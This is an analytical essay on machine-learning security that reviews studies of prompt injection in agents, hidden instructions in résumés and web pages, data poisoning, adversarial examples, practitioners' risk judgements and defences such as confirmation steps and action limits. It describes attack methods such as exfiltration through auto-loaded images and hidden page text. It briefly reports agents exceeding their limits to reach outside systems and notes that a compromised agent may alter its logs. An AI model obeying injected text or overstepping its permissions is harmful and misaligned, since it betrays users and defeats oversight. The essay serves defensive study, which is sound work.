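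Wang and colleagues then rebuilt many of the incidents on computers without an internet connection. Each reconstruction had a control version that lacked only the suspected cause. In 13 reconstructions involving untrusted components, agents based on five current models caused the reported harm in 49 to 73% of runs, depending on the model, and never in the controls. No other cause had such high rates. The researchers selected cases where harm had already occurred, so these percentages don't show how often a bad component causes harm in general. They do suggest that the agents rarely detected problems with a tool, and that owners can't rely on the model for this check.

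The 21 incidents are not evidence about backdoored models, because a malicious package is an ordinary software attack that ordinary security has established ways of handling. Wang and colleagues also excluded any incident that they could reproduce only by training a model, which would rule out most cases of poisoned data. The absence of such cases from their results is therefore weak evidence of how often they happen.

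The incidents in this group show at most that somebody installed or approved a component, which reveals little about whether that person knew of the risk. A few developers in the earlier interviews worried about malicious packages or untrusted training data, but somebody with either concern could still download a popular model and test it only for accuracy.

### Prompt injection in assistants and agents

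Prompt injection requires even less of the attacker, who only has to get an assistant to read his text, for example by sending an email.

Wang and colleagues' collection includes 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on products already in use, 76 of them prompt injections. The injected text led the product to disclose data in 44 cases and to change a system without authorisation in 27. Nearly all the evidence on prompt injection comes from such demonstrations, as only two of the 72 incidents with real-world harm involved it. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) also cites one exploit from this period, EchoLeak, as confirmation that prompt injection affects production systems.

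The weakness is often in the product around the model. In four of the exploits, the product automatically displayed an image in the assistant's reply, and loading the image sent private data to the attacker without a click from the user. Wang and colleagues could not reproduce some of the leaks, including ForcedLeak, CamoLeak and one from the note-taking service Notion, until they restored product details that the original reports had left out. A developer who tests only whether the model follows instructions in suspicious text would miss this kind of weakness.

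How often an agent causes harm still depends a good deal on the model. Across 43 reconstructions in which the agent encountered an untrusted instruction, the share of runs that caused harm ranged from 0 to 28% among the five models. Some older attacks now work only on weaker models, so a company that switches to a cheaper model may reintroduce an old vulnerability.

In many of these products, the owner had left out a check between the model's decision and its effect. None of the five models caused harm when Wang and colleagues either required the user to confirm an action or added software that tracked where data came from and where it went. Checks for particular wording in an action were weaker, because rephrased attacks still caused some harm. Owners could also watch for assistants that contact an address unrelated to the user's request.

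Some of the exposed companies knew about prompt injection very well, so ignorance of the attack can't explain their vulnerabilities. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta helped design 41 test scenarios for a public prompt injection competition, and that Google's threat intelligence team has searched the web for real examples. Yet *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) showed that outsiders could still mislead agents made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and all three companies acknowledged the problems reported to them. Businesses that use these agents may know far less than the companies that make them, but neither study examined this.

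Developers can also increase the risk without meaning to. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, collected instructions to AI systems from real websites and tested 13 models on pages that contained them. The smaller models followed the instructions in up to 8% of trials when they received a page as plain text, compared with 0.2 to 1.1% when the page kept its structure. About 70% of the instructions were in parts of a page that a browser doesn't display, such as comments in the code. A developer who reduces pages to plain text, perhaps to save money, removes a clue that some of the text wasn't meant for a human reader.

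Website operators, not criminals, wrote many of these instructions, including 81% of those in the largest of the three data sources. Across the whole collection, common aims were to stop AI systems from using a site's content and to identify automated visitors. The operator is defending the site, but an agent that obeys the instruction still fails to do its user's task. A system owner who imagines only malicious hackers would not expect this.

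### Hidden text in résumés

Résumé screening is a good place to study prompt injection outside the laboratory, because every applicant writes the text that the software will read. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company. They looked for text that a computer can extract but a person can't see, such as white letters on a white page. A language model then judged whether the applicant had hidden the text on purpose.

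The software flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%. A manual check of a sample suggested that 86% of such flags were correct, which would mean about 1,750 résumés (0.9%) contained hidden text. Zhang and colleagues consider their estimate a lower bound, since the software may have missed some cases. They inspected 100 of the 61,151 résumés that had passed two different detectors and found no hidden text. This is reassuring but imprecise, because even if 3% of those résumés had contained hidden text, a sample of 100 would have had about a 5% chance of including none. Three percent would be some 1,800 missed cases, more than twice as many as the detectors correctly found in that part of the data.

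In more than 90% of the flagged résumés, the hidden text contained skills, a job description or other material about qualifications, but no instructions. Roughly 140 résumés, or about one in 1,400, contained instructions to the software. Most of the hidden text was therefore not prompt injection in the sense of making a model follow the attacker's instructions. The rate of hidden text was already between 0.6 and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, and the applicants of 2019 were presumably trying to fool keyword searches. The rate rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell back to 0.67% by late 2025, although the paper's abstract mentions only an increase. Hiding qualifications is more like evasion, or like spammers adding good words to their emails, than like an attack on a language model's instructions.

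This difference matters for an employer who wants protection from prompt injection. Zhang and colleagues tested three general-purpose detectors on 10,000 résumés, of which 100 contained hidden text. PromptGuard found five and PromptArmor seven, because both look for instructions and a list of skills is normal in a résumé. DataSentinel found 87, but it flagged nearly every résumé.

The effective precaution is to compare the text the software extracts with what a person sees on the page. The researchers' cheaper method does this for about a hundredth of a cent per résumé, or $20 for the whole collection. Making the comparison requires no knowledge of adversarial machine learning, but someone has to suspect that an applicant might hide something.

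Nobody knows whether the hidden text got anyone a job, because the résumés came without hiring decisions and Zhang and colleagues chose not to test the attack on working systems. According to *ResumeShield* (2026), controlled experiments have found that hidden self-promotion improves a candidate's ranking when the candidates are of similar quality and few of them use it, but that the advantage collapses when many do. If so, the applicants who hid text in 2024 and 2025 were few enough to benefit, at least where the screening software read it.

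hireEZ clearly knew about the problem by the time of the study, because it took part in the research and built both of the new detectors into its products. What the employers on the other side knew is a matter of guesswork. Some may have bought screening software without learning that applicants could manipulate it. Others may have known about prompt injection and trusted a detector that looked for the wrong thing.

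## How common attacks are and whether low concern is justified

Ignoring an attack can be sensible if it is unlikely, would do little damage or would cost too much to stop. Many practitioners think this is true of attacks on their models. They are probably right that most criminals have easier options than computing adversarial examples. It is much harder to establish how often criminals attack models by simpler means, because few organisations would notice.

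### Attackers' costs

In July 2022, an employee of the security company Sophos wrote on Twitter that adversarial examples were not the company's main concern. Konstantin Berlin, its head of AI, explained that plenty of more common attacks already got past detection, so he saw no reason to put this one first. He also thought that a criminal could easily compute an adversarial example but would find it harder to build a tool that could produce many varied attacks with no obvious pattern for defenders to recognise.

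In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) report this exchange and argue more generally that attackers weigh the gain from an attack against its cost, so they use the cheapest method that works. The gradients in the title are the calculations behind methods such as the fast gradient sign method. In August 2022, the researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures that then held more than 1,600 reports. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and one for "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

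The group included researchers at Meta and Norton, and its case studies draw on data that outsiders rarely see. One describes the four layers of defence Facebook uses to stop spam. The first looks for automated scripts, the second for fake or hijacked accounts, and the third for behaviour unlike that of normal users. Only the fourth examines the content, using the kind of model that researchers usually attack. A blocked spammer typically can't tell which layer caught him, and the same post may get different responses at different times.

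If each of the four layers missed 20% of spammers, independently of the others, 0.2⁴, or 16 in 10,000, would get through. Spammers who could always fool the last model would still have to pass the other three layers, and 80 in 10,000 would succeed. That is five times as many, but the system would still stop more than 99% of them. This is a good reason not to judge a system by its model alone. However, the other layers protect only companies that have them, and the case study gives no figures for how well Facebook's layers work.

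In another case study, the researchers examined a month of logs from a commercial phishing detector that uses image classifiers to recognise fake login pages. Out of hundreds of thousands of inputs, the detector had marked 9,174 as uncertain. The researchers went through about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. Attackers had used simple tricks, such as blurring the company's logo (23 pages), cropping it (20), writing the company's name in a different style (25) or leaving the name out (16). One page misspelled "Password" as "Passwrd". Apruzzese and colleagues couldn't rule out that an attacker had computed some of these changes, but guesswork seems much more likely.

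However, they searched only pages that the detector was uncertain about, which excluded any page it had confidently accepted as harmless. The sample therefore shows partly successful evasion and probably leaves out the best attacks, since a skilled attacker aims for confident acceptance.

The last case study is a 2021 competition in which contestants altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams achieved a perfect score. The winners, two scientists from Kaspersky, used 320 queries, compared with 608 for the third-placed contestant and 9,982 for the fourth-placed team. Researchers often measure an attack's effort by the number of queries, but the winners finished on day 42, while the third-placed contestant, working alone, finished on day 12. That is up to 84 person-days of work compared with 12, although the winners spent some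 of that time waiting to see how the others did.

At €400 a day, 12 days of work cost €4,800. This is a lot compared with the cost of blurring a logo, but not much for a gang that can reuse the method on thousands of pages. Berlin's argument has the same weakness, because once someone has built and shared a good tool, the next attacker doesn't have to pay for the engineering.

Apruzzese and colleagues present good evidence that attackers seldom need sophisticated methods, but the title of their paper is easy to misread as a claim that attackers leave models alone. Blurring a logo so that a classifier misses it is an evasion attack by the usual definition, and it harms the victim as much as a computed attack does. The phishing pages in the paper also suggest that crude evasion is routine where fooling a model is profitable.

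### Attacks that practitioners have seen

Public databases contain only incidents that somebody chose to publish. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Why do so?*, a short version of their survey of 139 people, that incidents covered in the media give a somewhat biased picture of the threat. They therefore asked practitioners anonymously whether they had ever encountered a circumvention of their AI systems.

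Twenty-four respondents (17.3%) had seen attacks, and eight of them had seen more than four. But only five (3.6%) described an attack on a model, three of them evasion and two poisoning. Six described data breaches, and four described other ordinary attacks, such as criminals using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The other nine gave no usable details.

Even some of these five are doubtful. Two of the evasion cases were image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the participants themselves doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. In the third, job seekers sent spam to optimise their search. One poisoning case, which like the three evasion cases required no mathematics, involved a partner company's employees who were labelling training data and, fearing that automation would replace them, stalled or sabotaged the work.

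The true share could be somewhat lower than 3.6% or a good deal higher. Leaving out the two vehicle cases gives 2%, and counting all nine unclear answers as attacks on models gives 10%. Sampling error alone would allow anything from 1.5 to 8%. Grosse and colleagues also note that the academics in their sample may have lowered the share. In reply to a later question, one participant said that users tested comments to see what triggered the company's spam filters and told each other how to get past them. This looks like preparation for evasion, but it isn't among the five cases.

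About half of the participants rated the chance of an attack on their AI systems in the next 12 months as low or very low, and 17% rated it as high or very high.

Organisations had more protective measures if they had experienced a circumvention, thought an attack likely or had used machine learning for longer. Organisation size made no detectable difference. Participants who reported prior knowledge of adversarial machine learning also had more measures in place. This pattern would be expected if people respond sensibly to risk, but the measures included documentation and incident response plans, so they weren't necessarily defences against attacks on models. Cause and effect may also run the other way, because a company with an incident response plan is more likely to notice a circumvention. Grosse and colleagues found nothing that predicted who had experienced a circumvention, though with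 only 24 cases they could easily have missed a real difference.

### Reasons for calling attacks irrelevant

Participants also explained why they considered particular attacks irrelevant to their work. Grosse and colleagues grouped these explanations by theme, and the table shows how often the most common ones came up.

| Attack | Outsiders have no access | Doesn't apply to this use | Doubts about attackers | Other common reasons |
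|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 14 | 9 | 8 | People check the data (5), another defence (5) |
| Evasion | 11 | 10 | 7 | A defence is in place (4), hard to do (3) |
| Membership inference | 3 | 10 | 3 | Data is not sensitive (9) |
| Model stealing | 7 | 13 | 3 | Hard to do (4), model soon replaced (3) |

Many of these are reasonable. One participant's training data came from clinical studies that the company ran itself, so an outsider would have little chance to poison it. Others were less convincing. Five answers about evasion referred to training data, which evasion attacks don't alter. One participant dismissed model stealing because the model would run on devices and attackers would have it anyway. Attackers then wouldn't need to copy the model through queries, but theft would still be a concern.

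Lack of access was the most common reason for dismissing both poisoning and evasion. A later survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), asked 271 practitioners what third parties could see and change. Of these, 72% said third parties had no access to their training data, and 48% said nobody outside could query their model. Only 4% had systems open to evasion by an attacker with full knowledge of the model, but 35% had systems open to evasion by an attacker without that knowledge. The researchers suggest that the small number of exposed systems may help explain why so few incidents have come to light.

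The systems may be less closed than they appear in the survey. Of the participants who said their training data was inaccessible, at least 42% drew some of it from public sources, where an attacker could tamper with it before the company collected it. The survey also counted clients as people within a company rather than as third parties, so a model that only paying customers can query could count as closed, even though a fraudster can become a customer.

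Participants who knew more about AI security were no more likely to restrict access. Grosse and colleagues suspect that the business model or the application determines who gets access. If so, a system that the business had no reason to open to outsiders may be safe from an attack its developers have never heard of.

### The claim that attacks are more common than people think

*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* claims the opposite, that attacks on machine-learning systems happen significantly more often than many practitioners realise. The only source it cites for this is a 2020 Microsoft blog post, *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think*.

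The post's evidence is that Microsoft had seen "a notable increase in attacks on commercial ML systems" over four years. This statement contains no number, and a rise from two attacks to ten would be notable. It also makes no comparison with what practitioners believed. The post cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that, through 2022, 30% of "AI cyberattacks" would use poisoning, model theft or adversarial examples. A forecast isn't a count, and a share of AI cyberattacks doesn't reveal how many there are. (Apruzzese and colleagues quote the forecast without the word "AI", which turns it into a much bolder prediction.)

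The post also announced a catalogue of attack techniques that Microsoft and others had compiled. Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems*, a trade-press report on that catalogue, called the risks real but not the most common. Just over two years later, Microsoft's *Six Security Considerations for Machine Learning Solutions* (2023) described such attacks as "not common today" but likely to become more common. The 2025 claim may still be true, but it is based on one company's impression from 2020, reported without details.

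Newer evidence doesn't settle the matter. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) consulted 23 experts on how to report attacks on agents. They write that the number of AI incidents is growing and that a significant fraction of those involving language models and agents concern security. But they also describe documented attacks on AI systems as relatively few and say that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen passwords and tampered software. They cite Apruzzese and colleagues and a 2024 study by Grosse and others for that preference, so their statement doesn't independently confirm that little has changed. However, the incidents that Wang and colleagues collected from 2025 and 2026 support the same conclusion, since prompt injection played a part in very few of those that caused real-world harm.

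### Few reports and little monitoring

The absence of reports is good evidence that attacks are rare only if somebody would probably have noticed them. Suppose an organisation suffers ten successful attacks, and each has a 5% chance of being noticed. The chance that it notices none of them is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

or about 60%. An organisation with a clean record could quite easily have been attacked ten times.

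Suppose a manager thinks it equally likely that her company has suffered ten such attacks or none, and then learns that nobody has noticed any. This would always happen if there had been no attacks, and would happen 60% of the time if there had been ten. The probability of ten attacks therefore falls from 50% to 0.6/(1 + 0.6), or about 38%. If monitoring caught half of all attacks and still nobody had noticed any, the probability would fall to about 0.1%.

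The 5% is an assumption, since nobody seems to know the real figure. Grosse and colleagues asked participants in the 2023 survey to rate, from 1 to 100, how likely they were to notice an attack. Half the answers lay between about 25 and 75, as they would if the numbers were random, and the researchers discarded the question. The practitioners Mink and colleagues interviewed weren't monitoring their models for attacks. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists model theft and manipulated inputs among the incidents that lack clear detection methods.

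A lack of reported attacks is better evidence against expensive fraud than against theft of models or data, because fraud is easier to notice. If a fraudster empties an account, somebody will look for the cause, although they may never trace it to the model. Copying a model or finding out whose records it was trained on leaves everything working as before.

Poor detection can't hide an unlimited number of attacks either. If victims notice 5% of successful attacks and publish a tenth of those, each published case represents 200 successful attacks. If the eight search results from 2022 are separate, relevant cases, they would represent 1,600 attacks, which is nowhere near an epidemic. If victims noticed only 0.5% of attacks and still published a tenth of those, the total would be 16,000.

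Better reporting would help. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), from the group around Grosse, proposes a taxonomy for AI security incidents. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but Pustozerova and colleagues note that only harm triggers this duty. A provider doesn't have to report an attacker who takes control of an agent but causes none of the harms the Act lists. The Act also requires companies to keep logs for at least six months, but a slow attack may go unnoticed for longer, and by then the evidence may be gone.

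### When a defence is worth its cost

The usual rule compares what a defence costs with the loss it prevents. If p₀ is the yearly probability of a successful attack without the defence, p₁ the probability with it and D the damage, the defence is worth its yearly cost C when

(p₀ − p₁) × D > C

Apruzzese and colleagues recommend this kind of reasoning. They suggest that a designer first estimate how likely an attack is from the attacker's costs and benefits, then combine that likelihood with the damage, and only then consider the cost of a countermeasure. They also quote a shorter rule, which is to pay x for a defence to avoid paying a much larger y if the attack succeeds. Taken literally, this rule leaves out the probability of an attack and would justify far too many defences.

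Suppose a defence costs €10,000 a year and halves the probability of an attack that would do €500,000 of damage. Under the short rule, it is worth buying because €500,000 is much more than €10,000. But if the annual probability of an attack is 1%, the defence prevents an expected loss of only €2,500 a year and isn't worth buying. It breaks even at 4%, and at 10% it prevents an expected loss of €25,000 and is clearly worth buying.

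Suppose two engineers don't buy the defence. One has looked at who can send inputs to the model and what they would gain, and estimates the probability of an attack at 1%, while the other has never considered the risk. Their systems are equally exposed today, and a survey that counts defences would not distinguish between them. But if their companies open the models to customers next year, only the first engineer will know which assumption has changed and have an estimate to revise.

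The value of asking can also be calculated. If the second engineer learns about the attack and considers 1% and 10% equally likely, the average is 5.5%. Without further information, buying the defence is the best choice, with an expected gain of €3,750 a year. A test that revealed the true figure would let the engineer buy the defence only if the probability is 10%, which raises the expected gain to €7,500. The test is therefore worth up to €3,750 for the first year alone. No real test is that reliable, but finding out who can reach the model may take only an afternoon.

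The surveys include people like both engineers. The participant with data from clinical studies had clearly thought about how an attacker might get in. At least some of those who dismissed evasion by talking about training data had not understood what evasion is. Low concern is therefore a considered judgement in some cases and ignorance in others.

### Where low concern is defensible

Low concern makes sense where outsiders can't influence the model's inputs or training data, little depends on a single answer, and somebody would notice a bad result. A model that forecasts a manufacturer's demand for spare parts from its own sales records meets these conditions. An attacker would have to break into the company's systems first, and could use that access for something more profitable. If the forecast is badly wrong, the buyer will probably question the order, and the worst outcome is excess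 stock. Ordinary security is the better investment for this company, whether or not its staff know about data poisoning.

The same manufacturer might use another model to approve refund requests that customers submit online. Anyone can send a request, each fraudulent one that succeeds earns the sender money, and the resulting refund looks like any other in the accounts. Low concern is hard to defend here, as it is for spam filters, malware detectors and other systems meant to stop people who want to get past them. Such people will look for weaknesses whether or not they know a model makes the decision.

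Models in devices fall in between. A model that recognises spoken commands for a lamp is easy to copy but of little use to a thief. A face check used by dozens of apps is worth much more effort to attack, so a low estimate of the risk based on the effort of attacking a single device would be badly wrong.

### How agents change the estimate

Anyone can send text to a language-model agent that reads incoming email, which undermines the most common reason for dismissing attacks, that outsiders have no access. The argument that attacks take too much effort is also weaker than it was for adversarial examples, because the attacker doesn't have to compute anything.

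The potential damage can also rise. Pustozerova and colleagues emphasise that agents have a broader potential impact because they act directly on other systems, whereas older models mostly returned an answer. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic have recently exceeded their limits and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. These incidents show what an agent can reach, but they aren't evidence of how often outsiders attack, because the agents themselves caused them.

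Suppose a company's assistant answers employees' questions about holiday rules. A successful attack has a yearly probability of 1% and would cause €5,000 in damage, so the expected yearly loss is €50. The company then lets the assistant read incoming email and send replies with attachments, a change that may take a developer ten minutes and leaves the model the same. If the probability rises to 5% and the damage to €200,000, the expected yearly loss is €10,000, or 200 times as much.

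Few cases of harm from prompt injection are known so far, and an attacker who can get a password by phishing may not bother attacking the agent. But the record covers a short period in which companies were still giving agents new permissions, and attacks can also be hard to detect. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that the manipulated text may exist only briefly in the agent's working context, and that a compromised agent may alter its own logs. Past incidents are therefore a poor guide to the risk from an agent that recently received new permissions. Its owner can estimate that risk better by listing what outsiders can make the agent read and what it can do without approval.

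## Ways to close the gap and what they achieve

An owner won't list what outsiders can make a system read or do until somebody realises that the list is worth making. Teaching, public catalogues of attacks and better documentation are meant to create that awareness. System design and law can give some protection even where developers know little. Limits on what a model can trigger have stopped attacks in tests, but there is hardly any evidence that courses, catalogues or documentation have made a deployed model safer.

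### Teaching through practice attacks

Besides surveying professionals, Kakkad and colleagues tried teaching students through capture-the-flag challenges. In these challenges, which are common in security training, participants try to defeat a practice system and receive a code, the flag, when they succeed. The researchers wrote two challenges about a fictional bakery and allowed 15 minutes for each.

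In the first, participants typed sentences into a text classifier that retrained itself after every entry, until it was at least 80% confident in each of six test cases. This involved no attack, but it demonstrated that users' inputs can change a model. In the second, they had to poison a chatbot's training data so that it mistook a popular cookie for another product. Of the 15 students, 12 solved the first challenge and none solved the second, so nobody completed the only attack in the experiment. (About half of them nevertheless considered 15 minutes long enough for it.)

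The students rated their agreement with four statements before and after the challenges. Their interest in machine learning was high at the start and did not change. Afterwards, they rated such challenges more favourably as a way to learn about machine learning and slightly less favourably as a way to learn about security. More of them also rejected the statement that machine learning and security are unrelated. This last statement came closest to measuring knowledge, but students who had just spent 15 minutes trying to sabotage a chatbot could hardly have agreed with it. Kakkad and colleagues report no test of whether the students could explain poisoning or recognise it in another system.

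The students were also an unusual group. The researchers advertised for security or capture-the-flag enthusiasts, and 14 of the 15 students had done such challenges before. Ten specialised in information security and two in artificial intelligence. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about data scientists with no security background, who probably need the teaching most.

A better test would give the challenge to a random half of a group of working developers, then show everyone an unfamiliar system and ask what an attacker would need to defeat it. With about 40 people in each half, researchers would have a good chance of detecting a rise in correct answers from 20% to 50%. A few months later, they could ask who had tested their own model. The lesson should also cover defences, since the graduates Mink and colleagues interviewed could name threats but could not describe a concrete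 defence.

### Catalogues and vulnerability records

When Siva Kumar and colleagues argued for a shared catalogue of attacks in 2020, practitioners had little to consult. Later that year Microsoft, IBM, Nvidia, the US non-profit MITRE and others published the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which has since become MITRE ATLAS. It arranges attack techniques in a format that security teams already used for ordinary attacks, and adds case studies. Practitioners can also consult the OWASP list and the NIST taxonomy mentioned earlier.

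*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) takes most of its case studies from ATLAS. It leaves out cases without a second detailed source and cases, such as Tay, in which people did everything by hand. It adds some well-known papers, for a total of eight examples, several of which are academic demonstrations. Criminals clearly profited in only one, in which fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a Chinese tax office's face check and obtained $77 million. A practitioner who reads such a catalogue learns what attackers could do, but not how often they do it.

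There is much less evidence that practitioners use these frameworks. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* describes those from MITRE and NIST as practical, but warns that they require initiative and a high level of training, which are often missing. Practitioners who have never heard of evasion are also unlikely to look for guidance on it.

Vulnerability databases can reach people who aren't looking for the information, because security software can warn a company when a product it uses gets a new entry. *Adversarial attacks are a ticking time bomb, but no one cares* (The Next Web, January 2021) reported that a search of the main databases found no mention of adversarial attacks or adversarial examples in the more than 145,000 records of the US National Vulnerability Database. The search also found nothing in GitHub's security advisories or the reports on HackerOne,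 a site where companies pay outsiders to find flaws.

The search probably missed at least one adversarial attack because the record didn't use the academic term. A query for "machine learning" returned five records, including a flaw that let an attacker build a copycat model. This sounds like a case that Raff and colleagues describe, in which researchers read data that Proofpoint's spam filter had added to emails, trained a copy of the filter and used it to prepare a transfer attack. CERT likewise called the problem in its 2019 notice about Cylance a "concatenation bypass".

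Records of attacks on AI products now exist. EchoLeak, the prompt injection exploit mentioned earlier, received an identifier in the standard CVE system in 2025. This one entry shows only that the system can record such flaws, and keyword searches would not reliably count the rest.

An identifier also suits some attacks better than others, because it normally refers to a flaw in a particular product that a patch can remove. Microsoft could change the product that EchoLeak exploited, but no patch removes the general tendency of image classifiers to make mistakes on adversarial examples. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) proposed a different kind of database, in which practitioners would share examples of failures, such as videos in which a model missed an object, so that others could train their own models on them. The researchers expected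 this to turn some of the designers' "unknown unknowns" into "known unknowns". Even developers who had never read about an attack could benefit from training on the examples.

### Security fields in documentation

Developers who publish a model often attach a model card, a short document on its purpose, training data and performance. A datasheet does the same for a dataset. Neither standard has a section on security, and in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* Cara Appel proposes to change that. Her new section of the model card would cover:

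- how attractive the model is to attackers and who can reach it
- where the training data came from, and whether anyone cleaned it
- which defences the developers applied to the model
- how many queries a user may send, and what else hinders theft
- whether anyone has tested the model by attacking it

Datasheets would have four new questions, such as whether the dataset's purpose makes attacks more likely and whether there is a list of known successful attacks on it.

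The form's main benefit might come from the fields a developer can't fill in. Someone who has never thought about model stealing would have to look up the query limit and might discover that there isn't one. But a developer can also give a wrong answer in good faith, for example by reporting that the model is protected because the company has a firewall, and a criminal who publishes a model with a backdoor can lie on the form.

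Appel has not tested the proposal and acknowledges its drawbacks. Published details could help attackers, the person filling in the form may lack the information, and many people won't fill it in. She cites a study by Liang and others in which fewer than half of the models had a card, and fewer than 20% of the cards had anything under risks and limitations. If developers treated a security section the same way, fewer than one model in ten would have one. She suggests that an organisation could make the new fields compulsory for some of its staff, then attack the systems of both groups and compare the results, which would properly test whether filling in the form improves security.

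### Protection outside the model

Evtimov and colleagues at Microsoft Research and the University of Washington had full access to machine-learning systems with millions of users and looked for ways to attack them. Even attackers who knew every component and all the model's weights rarely succeeded on the first attempt. Many weaknesses were in the code that combined several models. If the first model let an invalid input through, the next one processed it anyway, and making each model more accurate did not solve the problem. The researchers don't name the systems or give success rates, so their findings are an experienced team's account rather than a measured comparison.

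They therefore advise companies to protect the system around a model that remains easy to fool. For example, an online shop might have an assistant that reads customers' emails and pays refunds.

Practitioners can first check a model's inputs, for example by removing text from an email that a person couldn't see. Evtimov and colleagues found such checks less robust and more improvised than the models behind them. One reason is that an invalid input is hard to define. A car should ignore a picture of a stop sign on an advertisement, but the usual training data doesn't label printed signs separately from real ones. The check is also often a model, so an attacker may be able to fool it too. If an attack fools each of two models 30% of the time, and they fail independently, it fools both 9% of the time. If whatever fools the first also fools the second, as can happen with a transfer attack, the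 second adds no protection.

One advantage of separate checks is that engineers can replace them quickly. Evtimov and colleagues saw companies struggle to update models because other software depended on the old outputs, so known weaknesses persisted for a long time. They recommend leaving the model unchanged and adding defences around it.

The shop can also limit what the assistant may trigger. Ordinary code could refuse any refund above €50, or any payment to a card other than the one used for the purchase. These limits hold even if an attacker fully controls what the model writes. The developer has to know that the model's output may be wrong, but doesn't have to understand prompt injection. A stricter version is sandboxing, which means running an agent in a closed environment where it can't, for example, post to the internet or change files. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026)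 describes this as effective, but it doesn't suit an agent whose job is to act on the outside world.

Logging means recording what the assistant read, decided and did, preferably in a place the assistant can't alter. A log doesn't stop an attack by itself, but attackers usually need several attempts, so the shop can use it to spot a series of failures and block the sender, as Evtimov and colleagues recommend.

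Finally, an employee can approve the larger refunds. The 2026 safety report warns that people tend to trust automated systems too much, and that many applications make decisions too fast for anyone to review. Reviewers also need to see the original material. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), researchers hid instructions in industrial documents that language models were processing. The instructions that aimed to falsify the result worked in 74 to 97% of trials, depending on the task. An employee who sees only the finished maintenance report is unlikely to notice a plausible but false figure in it.

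### When the model itself should be harder to fool

Raff and colleagues argue that measures like these are a better investment for most companies than a robust model, meaning one trained to resist adversarial examples. Robust models cost more to train and usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Suppose the ordinary model has accuracy A, the robust one loses z of it, and a share p of all inputs are attacks. The calculation assumes that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model handles attacks as well as it handles anything else. If all mistakes cost the same and the extra training is free, the robust model is better when

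z < p × A

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the company should accept an accuracy loss of up to 0.95 percentage points from a robust model. If attacks are rarer or the loss is greater, the ordinary model is better.

This depends heavily on the assumption of equal costs, as Raff and colleagues acknowledge. If a successful attack costs r times as much as an ordinary mistake, the condition becomes

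z < r × p × A / (r × p + 1 − p)

With r = 100, a loss of 0.94 points is acceptable even if only one input in 10,000 is an attack. A bank can therefore have good reason to want a robust model even if it is hardly ever attacked. Raff and colleagues also write that robustness helps most when the ordinary model is least accurate, but their formula implies the opposite, because p × A rises with accuracy.

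They recommend estimating p by checking a random sample of the model's decisions. If reviewers examine 300 and find no attack, the true share is probably below 1%. Ruling out a rate of one attack in 10,000 would take about 30,000 checks, and reviewers would have to recognise every attack they saw. Such audits are useful for detecting frequent attacks but can't exclude rare, expensive ones.

Raff and colleagues make an exception for models that companies ship to customers. In the Cylance case, they consider robust machine learning one of the few workable defences, because anybody could buy the product and study it. The same applies to models in phones, cameras and sensors, where an attacker can experiment unseen. Limits on actions still help. For example, a lock that recognises faces can also require a PIN.

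Some of their other risk ratings are a matter of judgement. They called poisoning unrealistic, partly because an attacker who has to alter a great deal of data would do better to put the effort elsewhere. But the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which as few as 250 malicious documents planted a hidden behaviour in a language model, whatever the model's size. Those 250 documents would make up 0.025% of a collection of a million.

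### European law

Practitioners tend to learn what their projects require, so a legal duty might change more than a course does. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists data poisoning, tampering with ready-made models, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality, and requires measures against them "where appropriate". A company that reads the article will know that these attacks exist. However, the article sets no specific threshold, and a company that misunderstands adversarial examples may conclude in good faith that no measure against them is appropriate.

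The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to most devices and software that connect to a network, with or without AI. Manufacturers must assess the security risks, sell products free of known exploitable vulnerabilities, prevent unauthorised access and supply security updates, normally for at least five years. Under the text adopted in 2024, they have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, and most of the other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

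These requirements should help with the ordinary weaknesses of small devices, such as open debugging connections and updates that don't verify the sender. It is less clear what they mean for the model. Almost any image classifier has known adversarial examples, so a very literal reading would make products that contain one impossible to sell. The Act defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could use effectively under practical operating conditions, which leaves room for argument about whether attacks that depend on stickers or lighting count. Most of the duties in both laws do not apply yet, so it is too early to tell whether they make models harder to attack.

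### What remains after the known defences

Developers can know about some problems, such as prompt injection, and still not solve them. People often compare prompt injection to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and the database carries them out. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never treats data as a command.

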